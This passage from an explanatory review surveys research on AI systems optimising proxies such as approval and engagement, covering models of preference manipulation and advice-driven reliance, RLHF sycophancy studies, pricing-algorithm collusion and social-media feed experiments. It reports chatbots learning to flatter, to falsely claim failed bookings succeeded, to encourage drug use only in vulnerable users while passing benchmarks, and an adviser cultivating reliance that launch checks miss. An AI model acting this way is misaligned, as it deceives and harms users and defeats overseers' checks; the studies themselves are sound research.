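Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Using only a person's initial preferences would protect Bob if he started in his natural state. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. The most cautious objective allows influence only when every possible version of the person would prefer it to having no system at all, so in Bob's case the system can do nothing.

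Influence is not necessarily harmful in this model. Teaching and therapy change people's preferences too, and Carroll and colleagues show that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers are given a different story. The mathematics therefore can't determine which version of Bob should judge the result. The deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often, and they assume the designer already knows how a person's preferences respond to every action.

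The model shows why harm is hard to measure. After Bob changes, his high ratings are sincere, so both his clicks and a satisfaction survey would indicate success. Researchers would need to know how he would have developed without the system, a comparison that randomised experiments try to provide.

### Advice that makes people more reliant

Some AI safety researchers have proposed restricting an AI system to answering questions, on the grounds that people can always ignore the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a paper from August, examines what happens to this safeguard if people come to rely on the advice. The model follows one person and one AI adviser. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes as follows:

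next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε reduces each message's effect as the person approaches complete reliance.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a flattering, engaging one that is slightly less useful but does build reliance. The flattering answer lowers immediate approval by c. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so approval also includes a bonus of α × ε. Building reliance therefore lowers approval in the current round and raises it in every later one.

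In one numerical example, c is 0.1, α is 1 and η is 0.01, reliance does not fade, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. If a person starts with no reliance, a single flattering message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and adds about 0.01 to approval in each later round, before discounting. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted return is about 0.097, so the adviser does best by always giving the helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, the return is about 0.102, which exceeds the loss, so flattery becomes worthwhile. If the relationship never ends, the adviser does best by flattering for 64 rounds and then stopping, by which time the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. If the adviser valued each round at more than 95% of the one before, it would flatter for longer, and as that figure approaches 100%, so does reliance.

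Oberman's main result is that a safety check at launch can miss the eventual loss entirely. Suppose a regulator certifies that the person hardly relies on the adviser, then requires that no message shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes this test automatically, even as reliance rises. Oberman proves that no limit based only on reliance at launch can usefully bound the eventual loss, because that loss depends on how far ahead the adviser plans.

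Oberman defines the person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Under this definition, a person can lose control without being harmed. An adviser that always recommends what they would have done anyway leaves them no worse off, but if they already rely on it, a change in its advice could harm them.

A fixed cap on how much a person relies on the adviser limits how much of this guarantee they can lose, but may leave the incentive to flatter in place. Erasing the adviser's influence often enough, for example by wiping its memory, removes that incentive but does not limit how much a trusting user relies on it within a session. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of earlier advice, and both lose some useful help.

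These results depend on strong conditions. Without the approval bonus for reliance, the adviser would have no reason to build reliance. In the model, flattery affects reliance but the quality of the advice does not, so a run of bad answers would not reduce it. The person either obeys or ignores each message, and can't use the information in it to form their own plan. Some results also require that the adviser can recommend any action the person might take. The model assumes that preferences stay fixed and that people's skills do not decline with disuse. Oberman notes that such a decline would add a loss that neither safeguard addresses.

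### What the models leave out

None of these models includes courts, competitors or users who can leave. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, people unhappy with the feed can't close their accounts. If they could, departures would reduce advertising revenue, and the proxy would then reflect some of what it omits. Bob can't complain to a regulator, and the person taking advice can't consult a second adviser. Oberman compares the adviser's incentive to build reliance to the incentive firms have to attract customers with low prices and raise them once it is hard to switch. Some results in economic models of such firms depend on competition between them, but his model has a single adviser. His guarantees cover only individual relationships, and he leaves open whether institutions could keep a cap in place if the people running them were also users.

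A model of one system is therefore not enough to predict that a society will lose control. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly notes that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, do not directly address which models would be informative about outcomes as extreme as extinction. Experiments on trained systems can test some of a model's assumptions, such as whether training on approval produces flattery, but not the effects of institutions the model leaves out.

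On the five questions, the models make a gap between proxy and target almost certain, but they predict harm only under particular conditions. Bob's case shows that his own ratings may not reveal the gap. The models can't establish whether anyone has the authority to correct a real system, or has used it, because they either assume correction or exclude it. Oberman's model gives a reason the effects could grow over time, but only if reliance raises approval and the relationship lasts long enough.

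## Laboratory experiments on chatbots and pricing algorithms

Oberman's adviser flatters because flattery increases the reward he gives it. Real chatbots flatter only if something in their training or instructions leads them to, and researchers can look for the cause in laboratory experiments. They can retrain a chatbot with a different reward, or give two groups of people different chatbots, and attribute the difference in results to that change. But the researchers also choose the conditions, which may be rare outside the laboratory.

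### How approval becomes a training reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they usually train it to give answers people approve of, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. People compare answers. Paid raters see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
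2. The reward model, also called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score r, and its training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.
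3. The chatbot learns to score well. It writes answers to a large number of requests, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Optimisation can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The preference model then scores the agreeable answer about 0.2 higher. Fully optimising the chatbot multiplies its odds of giving that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. A chatbot that originally agreed half the time would agree about 60% of the time if β were 0.5, and about 98% of the time if β were 0.05. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the preference data alone how sycophantic the chatbot will become.

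### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at the AI company Anthropic, was the first large test of this explanation. It examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also praised arguments more when the user claimed to like them.

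To find out why the assistants were sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

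Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, the chosen one became less likely to bend to the user's beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

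In a harder test, the researchers told a chatbot to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each and used the Claude 2 preference model to choose the best. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, against about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers. Like the employer's noisy test, the preference model helped, but much less than a better measure could have.

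Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since re-examined the preference data in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They argue that earlier work often counted any agreement as sycophancy, although a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They had a language model rate how agreeable each answer was and judge whether the user's claim needed correcting. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

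| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena dataset but against it by 2.3 points in the Community Alignment dataset. How much ratings favour flattery therefore depends on who the raters are and what they think their task is.

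These results are evidence against the simple explanation that people like flattery and chatbots learn it from them. They don't rule out that preference data contributes, because training can amplify a weak preference and because the comparison in the table, unlike Sharma and colleagues' analysis, does not hold other features of the answers constant. The researchers work for a company that trains chatbots, and their results depend on an automated grader, although it matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 examples.

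Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. The first arises when a language model, rather than human raters, grades answers against written criteria. The researchers deliberately chose 20 values that might lead such a grader to favour flattery, including empathy and social harmony. In a small Llama model trained for 1,000 steps, criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. The second source is personalisation. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points without further training.

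The 14 models are much newer than the five that Sharma and colleagues tested, and sycophancy has not disappeared. But the two studies used different questions and definitions of sycophancy, so they can't show whether it has become more or less common.

### Training on simulated users

A paid rater usually knows nothing about the user, and the chatbot has no information about the rater. If developers train on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person being flattered is also the one giving the rating, and the conversation may contain clues about what will please them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such feedback. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, also worked on the model in which a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

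The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. They set up four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble, and harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds of training.

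In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about urges such as taking drugs and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. When users were uncertain about doing something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and when they asked about politics, it learned to agree with their views, even extreme ones.

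Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and encouraged them to take drugs while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It still learned to target the vulnerable users when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

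An invented example shows how targeting vulnerable users can raise a chatbot's average approval. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Average approval is 79.0% if the chatbot gives everyone sound advice, 21.4% if it gives everyone harmful encouragement, and 80.2% if it gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users. A company that looked only at the average would see a gain of just over one percentage point, although every vulnerable user now received harmful encouragement.

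Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change either. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, it achieved only the kind of partial repair that Christiano predicted. The chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

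The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users rewarded harm. They concede that the conversations about harmful decisions are unrealistic, because users had good experiences after making the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In reply to the objection that the users were simulated, they cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led chatbots to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions.

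Williams and colleagues also tried planning horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They blame unstable training, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't confirm the mathematical prediction that a system with a longer horizon has more reason to change its users.

### What flattering advice does to people

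*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines whether flattery from chatbots harms people who ask for advice about personal conflicts. The researchers first tested 11 models on material that included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

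In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng questioned parts of the study's method and interpretation. The reply accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. It adds that the findings held when online workers replaced Reddit users as judges. Neither group resembles a close friend, who might agree more or less often.

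The three experiments that followed tested the effect on people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one.

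| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies higher. In the live conversation, the difference was 0.46 points for quality and 0.61 points for willingness to use the chatbot again. They also trusted the approving chatbot more. Neither the tone of the replies nor whether they were labelled as coming from an AI changed the effect on participants' view of their own behaviour. According to Stanford (2026), the university where most of the team worked, participants described the two chatbots as objective equally often.

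A company that trained on these ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to make amends. Whether this is a gap between proxy and target depends on who was right in the conflict. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the participant's side to be wrong, so the disapproving reply was the better advice by that standard. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

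The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect is due to flattery. Both chatbots in the live conversation were versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the April 2025 update that users criticised as too flattering. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The measured difference therefore combines the effects of approval and condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

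*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot, those with the flattering version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice. However, they spent no less time with other people, and the study found no significant effect on intellectual humility.

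A further experiment from the same team, with 1,099 participants, comes closest to a null result on the central claim. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and they were no less able to take the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict by narrowing their attention to themselves. The new result counts against this explanation, at least for a single conversation, but the experiment did not test people's willingness to repair the conflict.

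The evidence that people prefer flattering chatbots has been more consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and understood them. Earlier in the same work, participants had rated the flattering and neutral chatbots about equally for practical advice, so users may know that they are choosing comfort. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that participants rated an objective chatbot lower for respect than the most flattering version (an average of 3.66 compared with 4.47). The versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions or how long they kept talking, though they did differ on a measure that accounted for the direction of opinion change. Flattery can therefore raise one proxy, approval,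 without raising another, engagement.

Lawmakers have considered warning labels as a remedy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot that displayed different banners. A notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Everyone in this study used a flattering chatbot, so it does not repeat the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. The results suggest that users who know about the problem can't easily correct for it. Developers have the easier option of rewriting a chatbot's instructions, which is how the researchers in all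 these studies changed its behaviour.

### Pricing algorithms in simulated markets

Pricing software raises a different problem because its proxy may serve its owner very well. A shop wants profit, which its software can measure directly. Society tolerates this aim because competition normally forces shops to charge less and serve customers better. If rival shops' software learns to avoid competing, profits rise and customers pay more, even though each system has done what its owner wanted.

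Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market with a few firms. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is the price firms would settle on if each maximised only its current-round profit.

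The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a value, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation was the set of prices from recent rounds. After charging a price, it updated the entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on the future. The algorithm mostly charges the price with the highest Q in the current situation, but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often over time. The table covers different past prices, so the algorithm can learn to respond to a rival's price cut. It can also learn that a price cut today leads to worse rounds later, because the update includes the value of the next situation.

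The algorithms might have charged high prices because they had learned to collude, or because they were poor learners that had not discovered that undercutting a rival was profitable. Their response to a price cut distinguishes the two explanations. Calvano and colleagues found that a cut set off a limited period of low prices as punishment, followed by a gradual return to high prices.

Another example with invented figures shows how punishment keeps prices up. Two firms each earn 10 per round at the high price and 6 at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 for one round, so it gains 4 if it isn't punished. If both firms then charge the competitive price for two rounds before returning to the high one, it loses 4 in each of those rounds. With δ at 0.95, the total change is 4 − 3.8 − 3.6, or about −3.4, so the firm does better by keeping its price high. Human cartels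 use the same threat, but they usually have to agree on it, and competition authorities look for evidence of the agreement.

Critics of the experiment point out that Q-learning is very slow and can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would take almost 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds. At one change a minute it would take just under a year, but a real market is unlikely to stay the same for that long. A firm could avoid the wait by first training its software in a simulation. That only partly answers the criticism, because software trained against one simulated rival may behave differently against a real competitor that uses different software.

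Language models weaken the objection because they already have general knowledge and do not need a long period of trial and error in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let such models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The researchers' analysis suggested that the models kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. A firm could therefore raise prices by accident through its choice of words, but a firm or regulator that knew which words mattered could also lower them.

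Other simulations have produced other kinds of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The firms divided the market without exchanging messages, each specialising in different products. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which sellers and the platforms that host them separately learned to exploit the biases of AI agents that shop for people.

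The simplicity of the simulated markets is a more serious limitation than the learning time. A simulation has a handful of firms, customers whose tastes follow a fixed formula, and usually no newcomer who could profit by charging less. Calvano and colleagues answered part of this objection by showing that prices stayed high when they varied the number of firms, gave them different costs and demand, and added several kinds of uncertainty. However, *Institutional AI* notes that the stability of high prices depends on when firms set prices and what they can observe about each other, which vary in real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), a policy article by Calvano and colleagues, called collusion by algorithms a real risk whose seriousness was still hard to assess. Assessing it requires price data from real markets, because a simulation can show that algorithms are able to collude but not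 how often firms use them in conditions where they would.

On question 1, the experiments show that approval can diverge from good advice when a chatbot is flattering, and that profit can diverge from customers' interests when pricing algorithms stop competing, but only under conditions the researchers chose. On questions 2 to 4, researchers could detect these gaps and change the systems' behaviour, but participants often could not detect the flattery, and standard benchmarks missed the targeted manipulation. On question 5, three weeks of flattering advice made people somewhat more inclined to consult a chatbot, but no experiment tested whether they would find it hard to stop. The experiments also cannot show how often these mechanisms operate in products people use.

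## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies have long ranked posts by engagement, so researchers can use feeds to study a proxy in a product people already use. They change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories lacked this comparison.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

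When a user opens the app, the platform orders the posts in four steps.

1. It collects posts that the user might see, from accounts they follow and often from others.
2. A machine-learning model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it or replying to it.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results to get a score.
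4. It shows the posts in order of score, highest first.

In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of user action, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this example with invented figures, a like has a weight of 1 and only the weight of a reply changes.

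| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| An angry political post | 5% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Raising the weight of a reply from 2 to 10 moves the political post above the photo, and the order switches at 3.75. The posts and the user's habits stay the same, and the engineers who raised the weight may only have wanted livelier conversations. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, covered later among the company records, was of this kind. Companies also use A/B tests to find rankings that keep users coming back, the process Christiano considered close to real steering.

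### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited the ranking on Twitter (now X) with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets on each person's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Everyone rated tweets from both timelines, so differences between people can't explain the results. But the audit didn't have participants use one timeline for weeks, so it can't show lasting effects.

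The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan than those in the chronological timeline and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. This is a fairly small difference. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random engagement-ranked tweet would be more partisan than a random chronological one about 57% of the time. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after the engagement-ranked tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

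Readers reported that the engagement-ranked tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because people who enjoy a platform should return to it.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so the proxy weakly agreed with users' stated wishes overall but diverged from them on political tweets.

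Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by these stated wishes and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan. However, almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they reduced hostility without making the timeline more one-sided. These timelines are only a rough guide to what a platform could do, because Twitter can choose from far more than 20 tweets, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of the 20 used here.

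### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of lasting effects took place during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first instead of their usual feed. Around 40,000 people volunteered, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

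Users with the chronological feed engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation (hostility towards people who support the other party). On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was about 69% higher in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one.

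*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that changed what people saw instead of the order in which they saw it. Researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably. The estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. These results count against the simple claim that a feed makes people hate their opponents by surrounding them with like-minded sources.

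### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) targeted hostile posts directly. The researchers built a browser extension that changed each participant's X feed before the participant saw it. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that had at least four.

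The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer before the 2024 election. For the first three days, the extension left their feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds in one experiment (727 people, including controls) and added flagged posts to some people's feeds in the other (529 people, including controls). Exposure to such posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

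Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to three years or more of rising hostility in the United States, which makes a change of two degrees sound larger than it is. The true size of the first effect may be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the survey afterwards showed no significant difference.

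Reducing exposure to hostile posts had no detectable effect on how often people liked or reposted things, or on how long they stayed on X. Three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience. X could therefore probably hide much of this content without losing much engagement, although a larger study might detect a small loss. Piccardi and colleagues also found that flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, so engagement ranking may favour political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular.

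An effect measured over a week might later fade, or users might drift away over several months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets with a range of political views.

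Across all five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the difference in warmth between a person's own party and the other one fell by 1.5 degrees. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while use of X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and knowledge of the news did not change. The alternatives therefore reduced engagement little, but their benefits were also small. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if platforms adopted such rankings for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to them, but nobody has tested this.

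### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the experiments described so far began with people who already had an algorithmic feed. If such a feed changes people when they first use it, removing it years later may not reveal the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement.

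The researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 (76%) had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 (24%) had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everybody to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they mostly or always did. This produced two experiments. Some of the people who began with the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, some of those who began with the algorithmic feed switched it off, and the rest of each group changed nothing. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, with positive values for more engagement or more conservative views.

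| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
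| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. The algorithm did not make people identify more strongly with a party or dislike the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties may be too rigid to change in seven weeks.

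The experiment that switched the algorithm off had about three times as many participants as the one that switched it on. If switching it off had reversed the shift, the results would very probably have shown the reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow. Its feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27% compared with 22%) and fewer from news organisations (11% compared with 27%). Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so a user who later switches the algorithm off keeps seeing those activists. In line with this, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative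 accounts than the feeds of people who had not. That comparison depends on the minority of participants who ran a browser extension, so it is less certain than the main result.

The two groups also differed before the experiment began. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not measure everything. For example, people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to new posts. The researchers also did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people. They inferred persistence by comparing two groups, which is weaker evidence than following one group through both changes.

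If the explanation is right, a regulator could order X to turn its algorithm off, and X could comply within a day, but users' feeds and opinions might still reflect what the algorithm had shown them. This is far from lock-in, because anyone can unfollow an account. But people would first have to notice that the algorithm had influenced which accounts they followed, when as they see it they just followed accounts they liked.

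A conservative shift is not a harm in itself, and another algorithm might move people in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on users' well-being. They can't tell whether the political slant came from the pursuit of engagement or from other choices by X's owners. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content.

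### Why the Meta and X results differ

Piccardi and colleagues tested a different change from the Meta study, so their results conflict with it less than suggested by an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, who called their study a direct challenge to the Meta result. Guess and colleagues replaced a whole ranking system, and the new feed had less of some undesirable content and more of other kinds. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one narrow class of posts. A feed can therefore contain posts that make people more hostile even if replacing its algorithm with a chronological order has no overall effect.

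The results of Gauthier and colleagues also agree with the Meta result where the two can be compared. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and doing so on X had no detectable political effect either. Affective polarisation did not change on either platform. Unlike the Meta study, the X study also tested switching the algorithm on and asked about current events, on which opinions may shift more easily than party loyalties. The explanation based on followed accounts may also apply to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the algorithm, and it reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

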